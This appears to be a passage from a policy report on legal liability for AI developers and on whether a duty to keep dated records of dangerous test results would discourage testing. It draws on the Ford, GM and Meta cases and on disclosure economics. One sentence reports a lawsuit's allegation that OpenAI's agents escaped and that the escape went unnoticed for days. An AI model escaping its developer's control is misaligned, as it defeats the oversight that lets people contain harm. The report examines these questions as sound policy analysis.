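The plaintiffs had several dated documents. A report of September 23, 1970 called the Pinto the car line with the "most difficulty" in meeting a proposed federal fuel-leak standard. In April 1971, a meeting chaired by a vice-president discussed a report that recommended delaying the installation of protective devices in all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976. The devices cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. Ford built Gray's Pinto in October 1971.

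Harley Copp, the former executive responsible for the crash tests, testified that Ford's top managers went ahead with the car knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that cheap fixes existed. His successor, who defended the car at trial, admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award, finding substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability of injury.

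The defendant's knowledge can matter little to other claims arising from the same crash. The case brought by Gray's family went to the jury only on strict liability, and they won $559,680 in compensation. The trial court had refused to let them seek punitive damages.

Ford objected that almost any design involves some possible risk, and the court agreed that the test should be whether injury was probable. That test would help the invented company on day 0, when its testers put the chance that the model could hack at 17%. By day 11 they thought it likely, but the patients would still have to show that managers knew injuries were probable. The company might reply that few customers are criminals, but that would be a weak defense for a company with millions of customers.

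Injury lawsuits also differ from reporting rules like the Consumer Product Safety Commission's in whose knowledge counts. Two Ford engineers had told Copp that they knew of the defects but were powerless to change the design. The court relied on the knowledge of vice-presidents who could change it. California law now requires clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible, so a tester's knowledge on day 0 wouldn't be enough. The patients would need to show when the result reached someone with real authority over the release.

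### Can one warning change a company?

In *The 6D effect*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper uses the Ford case to argue that a single written warning can make a company much more careful. He calls this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". If an employee emails a warning and the danger later causes harm, the victims' lawyers can obtain the email and show that the company knew. Managers who understand this have a reason to act as soon as they get the email. Casper advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and wants AI companies to require it.

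The Ford case only partly supports Casper's argument. Dated documents were essential to the punitive award, but the plaintiffs relied on crash tests, several reports and testimony from Copp, who ran the tests, rather than on one decisive email. The trial judge excluded a report that Copp cited as an example of Ford weighing safety against cost. Writing the documents also didn't make Ford careful enough to stop it from building the car. Managers today may fear lawsuits more than Ford's did in 1971, but Casper acknowledges that some companies respond by not putting their discussions of risk in writing.

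Casper misdescribes another of his examples, Hardwick v. 3M, a suit over "forever chemicals". He says it ended in a ruling against the company because it had known of the risks since the 1970s, but an appeals court ordered the case dismissed. Kethledge (2023) wrote for the court in *Hardwick v. 3M Company* that Hardwick didn't know which companies had made the chemicals in his blood and had no illness from them. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), the court ruled only on whether he could trace his alleged injury to the companies he had sued, not on what they knew.

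Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic than Casper about how records affect companies. They argue that good documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers, and cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that it can. Their claim seems plausible, though this evidence is professional opinion rather than verdicts. The invented company's discovery record would be its best defence if it had restricted access on day 0 and postponed the release after day 11, but would help the patients if it had done neither.

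### Liability without proof of knowledge

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a law under which victims wouldn't have to prove what the company knew. Its model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The law already treats some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, this way. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is "locked inside" a few developers' laboratories.

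The bill applies to harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but the developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model acted unexpectedly. A company that learned of the danger on day 0 would owe the same compensation as one that never learned of it.

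The developer's knowledge would still matter in a few places. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm over the next five years, and earlier test results could help show what was foreseeable. The bill also leaves negligence and product liability claims intact, so victims could still use the record of when the developer learned of the capability to seek punitive damages. The bill's six-year time limit runs from when someone discovered, or should have discovered, the injury, so the date the developer learned of the capability doesn't affect it.

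An attack that killed three patients at one hospital would fall far below the bill's threshold for deaths and might not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The patients' families would probably have to rely on existing law. The institute's paper *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that courts are unsure whether AI models are products. If a court decided that the model was a service, the families could lose their strict liability claim and have to prove negligence. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would define frontier models as products.

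A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would instead make a developer's knowledge more important. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from the act the governor signed in July, would protect developers that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Victims would need evidence that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead, and a discovery record might be the only source.

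### Getting the evidence, and keeping it

In litigation discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, unless they are privileged or producing them would be disproportionate to the case. Ordinary injury suits don't face the automatic delay in discovery that applies in securities suits. The patients' lawyers could request test logs, the committee's minutes and messages between testers. They could also question employees under oath. A judge can limit who sees sensitive material, so the details of a weapons test needn't become public.

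A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The invented company would probably reach that point soon after the attack on day 50. Until then, it could delete its test logs unless another law required it to keep them. If it routinely deleted logs after 30 days, the day 0 result would be gone before the attack.

Once a company has a duty to preserve evidence, a judge can order it to suspend its normal deletion. In May 2025 a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted about four months. If a company loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, a federal court can take measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties are telling the jury to assume that the missing files were unfavourable to the company,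 or deciding the case against it. Both require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

A law requiring developers to keep discovery records for five years would close the gap before day 50. But a developer that broke it wouldn't automatically face these penalties in a patient's lawsuit. According to the official notes to the federal rules, a separate legal duty to keep information doesn't necessarily create a duty to keep it for a particular case. A legislature that wanted courts to draw conclusions from a missing discovery record would do better to write that into the law.

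### Testing under legal privilege

A company can refuse to hand over some documents by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how developers might use it for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to the paper, no court has directly ruled on whether privilege covers red teaming. Most courts ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal or commercial, so merely copying a lawyer into an email about a routine test won't protect the email.

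Eichen and colleagues base their method for keeping a study of legal risks privileged on lawsuits over a data breach at the retailer Target. The company ran two investigations, one for business purposes and one directed by outside lawyers so they could give legal advice. Because Target had kept the two separate, the court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged. An AI developer could similarly have one team measure what a model can do and another, hired and directed by outside lawyers, study its legal risks. They recommend using different testing firms for the two and showing the privileged results to as few employees as possible.

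A company can't keep a report out of the other side's hands merely by routing it through lawyers. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report a security firm had prepared under the direction of the bank's lawyers, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway. The same reasoning would apply to most capability evaluations, because developers run them to decide whether a model is ready for release and their own safety policies call for them.

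At the invented company, the automated test on day 0 and the rerun on day 4 would almost certainly count as ordinary business, so they would not be privileged. If outside lawyers had hired the experts who reported on day 11, that report might be privileged, but the facts in it would not be. The patients' lawyers could ask a tester under oath what the model could do and when she found out, even if she had learned it only from the privileged report. Privilege can therefore protect the experts' reasoning but not the discovery date. In practice, though, a tester's memory of a date three years later is much less reliable than a document.

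Privilege also conflicts with developers' need to share results. Eichen and colleagues warn that showing results to regulators or the public can forfeit the protection, sometimes for related documents too. They consider it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. A developer that followed this advice could publish little in a system card, and its engineers might not hear about a danger they could fix.

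A company would have a harder time claiming privilege for a record that the law requires, because it would have to write the record whether or not it wanted legal advice. But in 2014 a federal appeals court let the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root keep an internal investigation privileged, even though government rules required such investigations, because one of the investigation's significant purposes was to obtain legal advice. A law on discovery records could avoid this dispute by requiring only facts, such as scores and dates. Lawyers could put their advice about those facts in a separate document.

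### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which removes the doubt American plaintiffs face about whether software counts as one. Models already on sale by that date stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification later can bring one under the new directive.

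Injured people don't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. This is difficult without access to the company's internal evidence. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

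If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the claimants must still prove that the defect caused their injury, unless another presumption applies. The rule doesn't require proof that the company meant to hide anything, whereas an American judge needs such proof before telling a jury to assume that lost electronic files were unfavorable to the company. A developer that refused to hand over the results of its hacking tests could therefore lose the argument about defectiveness without the court seeing them. The directive is less clear about a company that never made a record, since a company can disclose only what it has.

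The discovery date could also affect one of the company's defences. Some countries let a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company itself knew. But a developer whose own testers found the danger on day 0 could hardly claim that it was undiscoverable on day 35. Judges have yet to settle whether a model is defective because criminals can misuse it.

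### What current suits allege

The injury suits now pending mostly concern conversations with chatbots, not hacking or weapons. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death suits, including 30 new ones over its alleged role in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Eight state attorneys general sued the company separately on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

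In one of the best-known suits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their first amended complaint includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Winning on strict liability would let them avoid much of the dispute over what OpenAI knew.

The family alleges that OpenAI knew a good deal. Its systems had classified 377 messages as self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reports. The original complaint alleged that the company could have stopped such conversations or sent them to a person for review, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Automatic flags raise the same problem as the invented company's score on day 0. They establish when a computer classified a message, but the family may also have to show when,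 if ever, an employee saw it, or that a careful company would have had someone look.

The amended complaint, filed that October, focuses instead on OpenAI's decisions. The family alleges that OpenAI twice removed protections from its instructions for handling conversations about suicide. The second change was in February 2025, about two months before Adam's death, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*. The family's lawyers say in a *News Alert* (2025) that this changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in TIME that the new theory could increase any damages, and that the lawyers will have to prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. A dated policy change is useful evidence for this because someone had to decide to make it.

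OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. If a jury agrees that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, it won't matter when the company learned of any danger.

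Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) shows what plaintiffs can allege before they have seen a company's files. It states that the defendants "knew their product was dangerous". It quotes a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and an employee's remark that the company planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week. If that is true, the testers may have had little time to discover any dangers, which would better support a claim that the company should have known about them than a claim that it did know.

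In the unfair competition suit they filed on November 12, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits also allege knowledge, but of a general kind. They allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The complaint's introduction relies largely on public statements, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements can help show that a danger was foreseeable, but they don't establish that a company knew on a particular day what a particular model could do.

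Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. An order about future conduct depends less on when a company discovered a danger than a claim for compensation does. The groups' allegation that OpenAI took days to notice its agents' escape in July could matter more in an injury suit. A company that discovers a danger late can say that it didn't know in time to prevent the harm, but the victims can answer that a careful company would have been watching for it.

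## How a duty to record can discourage testing

A law that makes developers record what they find could lead some of them to test less or write less down, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A company that never tests its model for hacking skill, for example, has no discovery date that anyone could use against it.

If such a law applied to the invented company, its managers might worry about who would read the record. They could test less, by cancelling the hacking test on day 0 or, less conspicuously, by not ordering the rerun on day 4. They could run every test but have testers report the scores to their manager in person instead of in writing. Or they could write everything down in noncommittal terms, such as "performance above expectations in one domain".

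Testing less does the most harm, because nobody learns of the danger. If the company tests but avoids writing down the results, somebody knows and can add safeguards, although colleagues who weren't involved may never hear about it. Vague wording does less harm if the entry includes the raw scores, but it can hide when anyone understood them.

### Why a seller might prefer not to know

Economists have mostly studied the choice to test less, using models of sellers who decide whether to learn how good or safe their product is. Their starting point is a result called unraveling. Suppose every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free. The best seller reveals its quality to stand out, the next best then does the same, and eventually buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Sellers would then reveal everything without any law, as Dranove and Jin (2010) explain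 in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of this research. But the result needs strong assumptions, including that sellers already know their product's quality.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite dropped that assumption in 1985. In their model, the seller chooses whether to test, and buyers can't see whether it has. Without a disclosure law, a seller that hasn't tested can't prove that it isn't hiding a bad result, so it might as well test and reveal what it finds. If the law makes sellers disclose any results they have, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, and the seller may prefer not to test.

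Dranove and Jin present Matthews and Postlewaite's result as one about information that is costly to acquire, and suggest that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose them all. But Polinsky and Shavell (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010) and Bar-Gill and Porat (*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, 2017) say that Matthews and Postlewaite assumed testing was free. That makes the result more striking, because a seller might turn down even a free test.

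Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can make a thing more valuable from mere foreknowledge of what it is worth. In his model, sellers who may keep bad news to themselves search too much, because they profit from good results and bury the rest. A duty to disclose corrects this, so he favours it for sellers. (Buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, or they won't bother to search.)

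Polinsky and Shavell applied similar reasoning to dangerous products and found that a disclosure law could make society better or worse off. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A firm earns $10 million if buyers know its product is safe, $2 million if they know it is dangerous, and $6 million if they know only that half of all products are dangerous.

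Under a disclosure law, a firm that tests has an even chance of earning $10 million or $2 million. That averages $6 million, which is what it would earn without testing, so no firm would pay for a test. (In the full model, a firm gains something from testing because it can adjust its price to the result, but usually less than society gains.)

Now suppose firms may keep quiet, and 40% of them test. Half of those, or 20% of all firms, find that their product is dangerous and stay silent. The 60% that never tested are silent too. Buyers realize that one in four silent firms is hiding a dangerous product, so a silent firm earns only $5 million. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $10 million or $5 million, which averages $7.5 million. Testing is therefore worth $2.5 million, and any firm that can test for less will do so.

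Under a disclosure law, buyers learn every existing result, but companies that are free to keep quiet run more tests and so have more good news to share. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect matters more. The case for allowing silence looks weaker for dangerous capabilities. The benefit in their model is more good news for buyers, but hospitals and governments mainly need to hear the bad news about AI models, and they may not be the developer's customers.

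Another possible benefit of silence is that a company might find a danger and quietly fix it. Bar-Gill and Porat consider this in a model where sellers already have suspicions before they investigate, such as a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations. If she must disclose a surveyor's report, she may not hire a surveyor, because without a report her house sells for the same price as others whose owners haven't looked. Owners with less to fear have more reason to investigate, to prove their houses are sound. If owners could keep the report private, more of those with water under the house might investigate and repair the damage before selling.

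A developer whose last model came close to a capability threshold is much like this homeowner. It has the most reason to expect bad news, so its tests would be the most useful to the public. Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a compromise in which the seller must disclose only after the sale. This encourages more investigation than requiring immediate disclosure, but less than letting the seller stay silent permanently. A sealed discovery record that the developer opens years later would be roughly equivalent.

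They point out that a right to stay silent does little to protect a seller if the buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?", unless the seller is also allowed to lie. Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer that question under oath, so the developer couldn't rely on staying silent even if it had kept no formal record.

Polinsky and Shavell identify two situations in which a duty to disclose would not discourage testing. The first is strict liability, where buyers expect compensation for any harm, so the risk no longer affects what they buy and it makes no difference whether firms must disclose it. The second is one where the government could perfectly control how much firms test. Real testing rules are much narrower. American bicycle makers, for example, must test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

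All these models concern what sellers tell buyers, but a duty to record doesn't by itself give buyers any information. It affects a developer's decision to test mainly through what courts, regulators and investors might later do with the record.

### When a developer would skip the test

A simple calculation can show how this might work. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real company.

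| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of the test | $5 million |
| p | Chance that the model has the dangerous capability | 20% |
| m | Cost of safeguards, which prevent all the harm | $60 million |
| D | Cost to the developer of having a dated finding | $50 million or $100 million |
| q | Chance that the capability causes harm if there are no safeguards | 5% |
| H | Size of the harm | $10 billion |
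| L | Share of the harm that an untested developer expects to pay | 30% |

A developer that cares only about its own costs will test if

c + p(m + D) < p·q·L·H

The left side is the expected cost of testing. The developer always pays for the test, and if the test finds the capability, the developer also pays for safeguards and bears the cost of having a dated finding. The right side is the compensation the developer expects to pay if it doesn't test.

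Not testing costs 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $30 million. If D is $50 million, testing costs $5 million plus 0.2 × $110 million, or $27 million, so the developer tests. If D is $100 million, testing costs $37 million, so the developer doesn't test. Testing costs more than not testing whenever D is above $65 million. Raising L from 30% to 50% would raise the cost of not testing to $50 million, and the developer would then test even if D were $100 million.

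Testing costs society only $17 million, for the test and the expected cost of safeguards, and averts $100 million of expected harm. The $17 million excludes D because most of D is money that the developer would pay to somebody else. If D is $100 million, the developer would skip a test whose benefit to society is almost six times its cost. It would skip the test even if somebody else paid for it, because testing would still cost the developer $32 million.

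A new duty to record adds only part of D, because even without one, tests leave logs and emails that lawyers can demand. This developer would still test if the duty raised D from $20 million to $50 million, but would stop testing if it raised D from $50 million to $100 million.

Sometimes a developer would skip testing even without the record. If the chance that the model has the capability is 5%, not testing costs the developer $7.5 million and testing costs it $8 million, even when D is zero. The developer skips a test that would avert $25 million of expected harm because it expects to pay so little of the damage.

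Assuming that safeguards prevent all the harm also leaves out lawsuits by victims, so D must come from other sources such as regulators or investors. Suppose instead that safeguards prevent only 80% of the harm, and that a developer with a dated finding pays for 60% of the rest because the date helps victims prove their case. That adds $12 million to the cost of testing, and any further D above $5 million would stop the developer from testing. But if the record showed that the developer had acted responsibly, and this kept its share at 30%, the remaining harm would add only $6 million, and D could reach $35 million before the developer stopped testing.

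The developer may have a third option, to test and write almost nothing down. Suppose that an unwritten finding costs it only $20 million, because victims would have to rely on witnesses' memories. The table compares the expected cost of each choice under the original assumptions.

| Choice | If D is $50 million | If D is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $30 million | $30 million |
| Test and keep a dated record | $27 million | $37 million |
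| Test and write almost nothing down | $21 million | $21 million |

Testing without a record is the cheapest choice in both cases, so developers who fear a record may write less before they test less. A regulator could fine developers that fail to record a finding, but the effect would depend on D. If D is $50 million, an expected fine of more than $30 million per finding makes recording the cheapest choice. (If the regulator catches half of all violations, the actual fine would have to exceed $60 million.) If D is $100 million, recording costs more than not testing whatever the fine, and an expected fine above $45 million leads the developer to stop testing. A heavy fine for missing records can therefore discourage testing unless the law also makes not testing more expensive or a dated finding less expensive.

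### Chemicals that nobody tested

The law professor Wendy Wagner has argued since the 1990s that American courts reward manufacturers for not studying their products. Her main examples are chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. To sue, victims need scientific research linking the chemical to their illness, and the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do that research. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, concludes that it is "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance". She argues that a manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, while one that does may produce the evidence victims need, and that even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer.

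In the model above, this would mean a low L for companies that don't test and a high D for those that do. As evidence, Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. That figure is almost 30 years old, and it doesn't isolate the effect of lawsuits, because companies also skip tests that are expensive and that nobody requires. Wagner blamed liability rules only "in part", along with failures of markets and regulation. She noted that nobody appeared to have systematically measured how liability rules affect safety testing for slow-acting harms.

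Wagner (2004) extends her earlier argument about courts to regulators. She argues that existing laws don't require companies to assess the harm they may be causing, and penalize them with more regulation if they do. When the stakes are high, she says, companies also pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) describes how companies postpone or reduce their liability by controlling the research that courts depend on.

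Her argument fits some AI dangers better than others. She limits it largely to harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes, because causation is usually much easier to prove when the injury is immediate. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, everyone knows about the attack that day, but the patients may not be able to show which model the criminal used, or that he couldn't have done it without one. If they can't, the developer's expected share of the damage is low whether or not it tested.

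Wagner also distinguishes what a company could find out from what it can't. She cites a calculation that it would take six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. It would be unfair to accuse a company of choosing not to know something that hard to test. An AI developer that has tested thoroughly and still can't rule out a capability is in a similar position, but one that never reran a worrying test is not.

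In 1999 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles were slipping from park into reverse. A senior manager in DaimlerChrysler's vehicle safety office listed the pros and cons in a memo. One "significant risk" was that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The memo shows that the manager counted liability as a reason not to investigate, but doesn't show that liability decided the matter. Lawyers suing DaimlerChrysler later used the memo at a trial.

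### General Motors' words to avoid

The memo is known today partly because General Motors quoted it as an example in a lesson on what to put in writing, during a training session for engineers on January 31, 2008. The session's slides are an exhibit to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), which settled the regulator's investigation into how slowly GM had reported a deadly defect in its ignition switches.

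One slide lists dozens of "judgment words" for engineers to avoid, and the next gives replacements. The list includes terms that would look odd in any engineering report, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also ordinary words that a safety engineer needs, including "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "failed" and "serious".

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
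| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

The slides sensibly told engineers to replace "failed" with measurements, such as the length of a crack, and to make sure the company dealt with any risk they identified. A good discovery record would follow the same advice, because "86 of 226 challenges solved" is better evidence than "terrifying". But another slide reported that 34% of safety comments from employees who drove company cars contained "inappropriate language". Its examples of unhelpful comments included one from a driver whose family refused to ride in the car any more. That comment doesn't identify the fault, but it shows that somebody recognized a danger on a particular day.

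GM's list included the words that triggered its legal duty. A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. An engineer who writes that a switch "does not perform to design" describes the same fault without using those words. AI developers could similarly describe a result as "notable" instead of saying that it passed the alert level.

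The faulty switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports 124 deaths and 275 injuries. *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (Friedman, 2014) lists what GM knew and when. By 2009, a supplier had told GM that the airbags in one model wouldn't work unless the key was in the "run" position. In September 2012, a GM engineer explained in an email that a driver's knee could turn the key and disable the airbags. Senior executives received detailed briefings around the same time. A committee met on December 17, 2013, without agreeing to report the defect, and didn't meet again until January 31. GM notified NHTSA on February 7, 2014, more than 16 months after the email. It admitted reporting too late and paid $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related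 series of violations.

GM also commissioned an investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas, who reported that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they "believed GM lawyers did not want notes taken", according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The investigators found no order banning notes, so this belief alone may have been enough to stop employees from taking them. The journalist Vlasic writes that GM also checked employees' emails once a year for sensitive information that opponents could use against it. He reports that the investigation found no evidence of a cover-up, but argues that the legal department's actions obscured the defect.

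It is harder to show that the missing notes and careful wording delayed the recall. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports Valukas's finding that engineers failed for years to understand the link between the switch and the airbag failures. Employees were also reluctant to raise safety concerns, in some cases because this might slow a car's development. Those problems could have delayed the recall even if everyone had written freely. David Friedman, then the acting head of NHTSA, said only that the training "could have compounded" GM's failures. Still, engineers who can't write "dangerous" will find it harder to persuade a busy executive to keep reading, and NHTSA made GM disavow that part of the training.

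The GM case is therefore good evidence that companies change what employees write when they fear outside readers. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a duty to record, because GM was worried mainly about lawsuits and bad publicity. A law that required specific facts, such as a score, an alert level and a date, would leave less room for this kind of editing than one that required a description of the danger.

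### Phone calls and deleted messages

Some lawyers openly advise companies to write less about sensitive subjects. Maskin (2012), in *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance*, recommends that employees avoid creating unnecessary documents on matters that could end up in court, and "pick up the phone or meet in person instead". But he warns against keeping too few records, since a jury may think a company with no documents has something to hide. Good records can also show that the company took a concern seriously and dealt with it.

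MoFo's *Board Communications Can Become Evidence*, written in 2026 for company directors, gives much the same advice. It recommends live conversations for especially sensitive topics, and formal records for final decisions and the facts behind them. To illustrate the benefits, it cites a Delaware case in which a judge denied shareholders access to emails about a merger because they hadn't shown that they needed more than the company's formal board materials.

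If the invented company followed this advice, the minutes would include the safety committee's decision on day 20 and the test results the committee considered. The record might not include the conversation on day 4 in which a tester told her manager that the model was dangerous. An investigator could still find the test results, but would have trouble showing who had understood them before the committee met.

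Companies can also let messages disappear automatically. Google's internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and the company left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence for antitrust lawsuits. In 2023 Judge James Donato, hearing a case brought by the game maker Epic, found that Google had failed in that duty. He told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to the company, and the jury found against Google. The next year, a different judge criticized the deletions in the US government's case over Google's search engine but didn't penalize Google for them. The cases show that a large technology company was willing to risk angering a court rather than keep everything its employees wrote, though they were about competition, not safety, and deleting chats can't have discouraged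 testing.

A company that doesn't yet expect a lawsuit has much more freedom to delete messages. MoFo calls automatic deletion "perfectly acceptable, and often helpful" for directors who have no duty to preserve their messages. An AI developer could easily be in that position during the weeks between a first worrying test score and a model's release.

Current and former Meta researchers have described pressure on both their research and the records of it. In September 2025, they gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The whistleblowers said Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They said researchers could reduce the risk of such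 work by involving lawyers or describing their findings more vaguely. Sattizahn also said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved almost 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Those approvals are evidence against a general ban, but they don't show whether researchers avoided certain questions or softened their answers. If the whistleblowers are right, Meta was reacting to a leak and the publicity that followed, without any new duty to record. Many companies already fear that their internal findings will become public, so a new law would add to their existing caution.

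### Would AI developers test anyway?

A company can sell a chemical for decades without anyone studying whether it causes cancer, but AI developers need to test their models to build and sell them. They use tests to choose between versions during training, to decide whether a model is ready, and to persuade customers that it is better than its rivals. Many have also promised, in their safety policies or by signing the EU's code, to test their models. On this view, a duty to record would do little harm because developers will run the tests anyway.

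That is probably right about hacking. A model that can find flaws in software is valuable to companies that want to fix them. In the economists' models bad news drives buyers away, but a high hacking score may attract customers as well as regulators. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons. Developers want to know whether a model is good at biology, but few customers would pay more for one that can help a novice make a pathogen, so a developer that dropped those tests would lose little business.

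Even developers that have to test have a lot of control over how hard they test. They could use weaker prompts, stop an attack after three hours instead of 29, or not investigate an alert, and still truthfully report that they had run every test on their list. A chilling effect would probably show up first as less elicitation, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a missing test.

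A law that covers only some dangers could also change which tests developers run. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that when firms must disclose one aspect of quality, they may improve it while neglecting others. They also describe evidence that public report cards can lead hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A developer could similarly choose tests that are unlikely to reveal dangerous capabilities in its model, or test most carefully for hacking and weapons capabilities while ignoring a danger the law doesn't mention, such as manipulation.

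Keeping results out of writing is harder for AI developers than it was for GM's engineers, because test software creates logs automatically and large teams can't coordinate by phone. A developer could delete the logs, but it would lose data it needs to compare one model with the next. The evidence most likely to go unrecorded is people's judgments about the results, such as an expert's impression after an afternoon with the model or a manager's reason for not ordering a rerun. Stephen Casper's proposal that AI companies require employees to discuss dangers in writing is meant to get these judgments recorded.

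There appears to be no direct public evidence that an AI developer has cancelled or weakened a test because it feared a dated record, and no one seems to have measured whether disclosure laws have changed how much developers test. The closest evidence is opinion. For example, experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues predicted that legal fears would lead some companies to report too little, but this prediction is about sharing results rather than producing them.

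There is some evidence against this concern. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results that a lawyer might have preferred to keep private, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins. But no law required either company to record the date it first learned of these capabilities, and each could still choose when and how to describe its results. Their openness doesn't show how they would behave if they had to keep dated records that a court could read.

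Commercial pressure may be a bigger threat to testing than fear of records. If the Lines complaint is right that OpenAI rushed its safety testing before a launch, the company tested much less even though it had no duty to record, and a dated log would have made this easier to prove. A regulator that wanted to know whether such a duty discouraged testing would need to separate its effect from that of commercial pressure. It could compare how often alerts led to reruns, and how many hours of expert time followed, before and after a law took effect. Developers don't routinely publish those figures, so the regulator would have to start collecting them before then.

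## Protections meant to keep companies testing

The developer in the calculation stops testing once D, what a dated finding costs it, exceeds $65 million. A law can keep it testing by lowering D or by raising L, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for if it hasn't tested. Either change may require someone else to give something up.

| Protection | Effect on the developer's calculation | Who bears the cost |
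|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | Lowers D, because opponents can't use the report | Injured people and regulators, who lose evidence |
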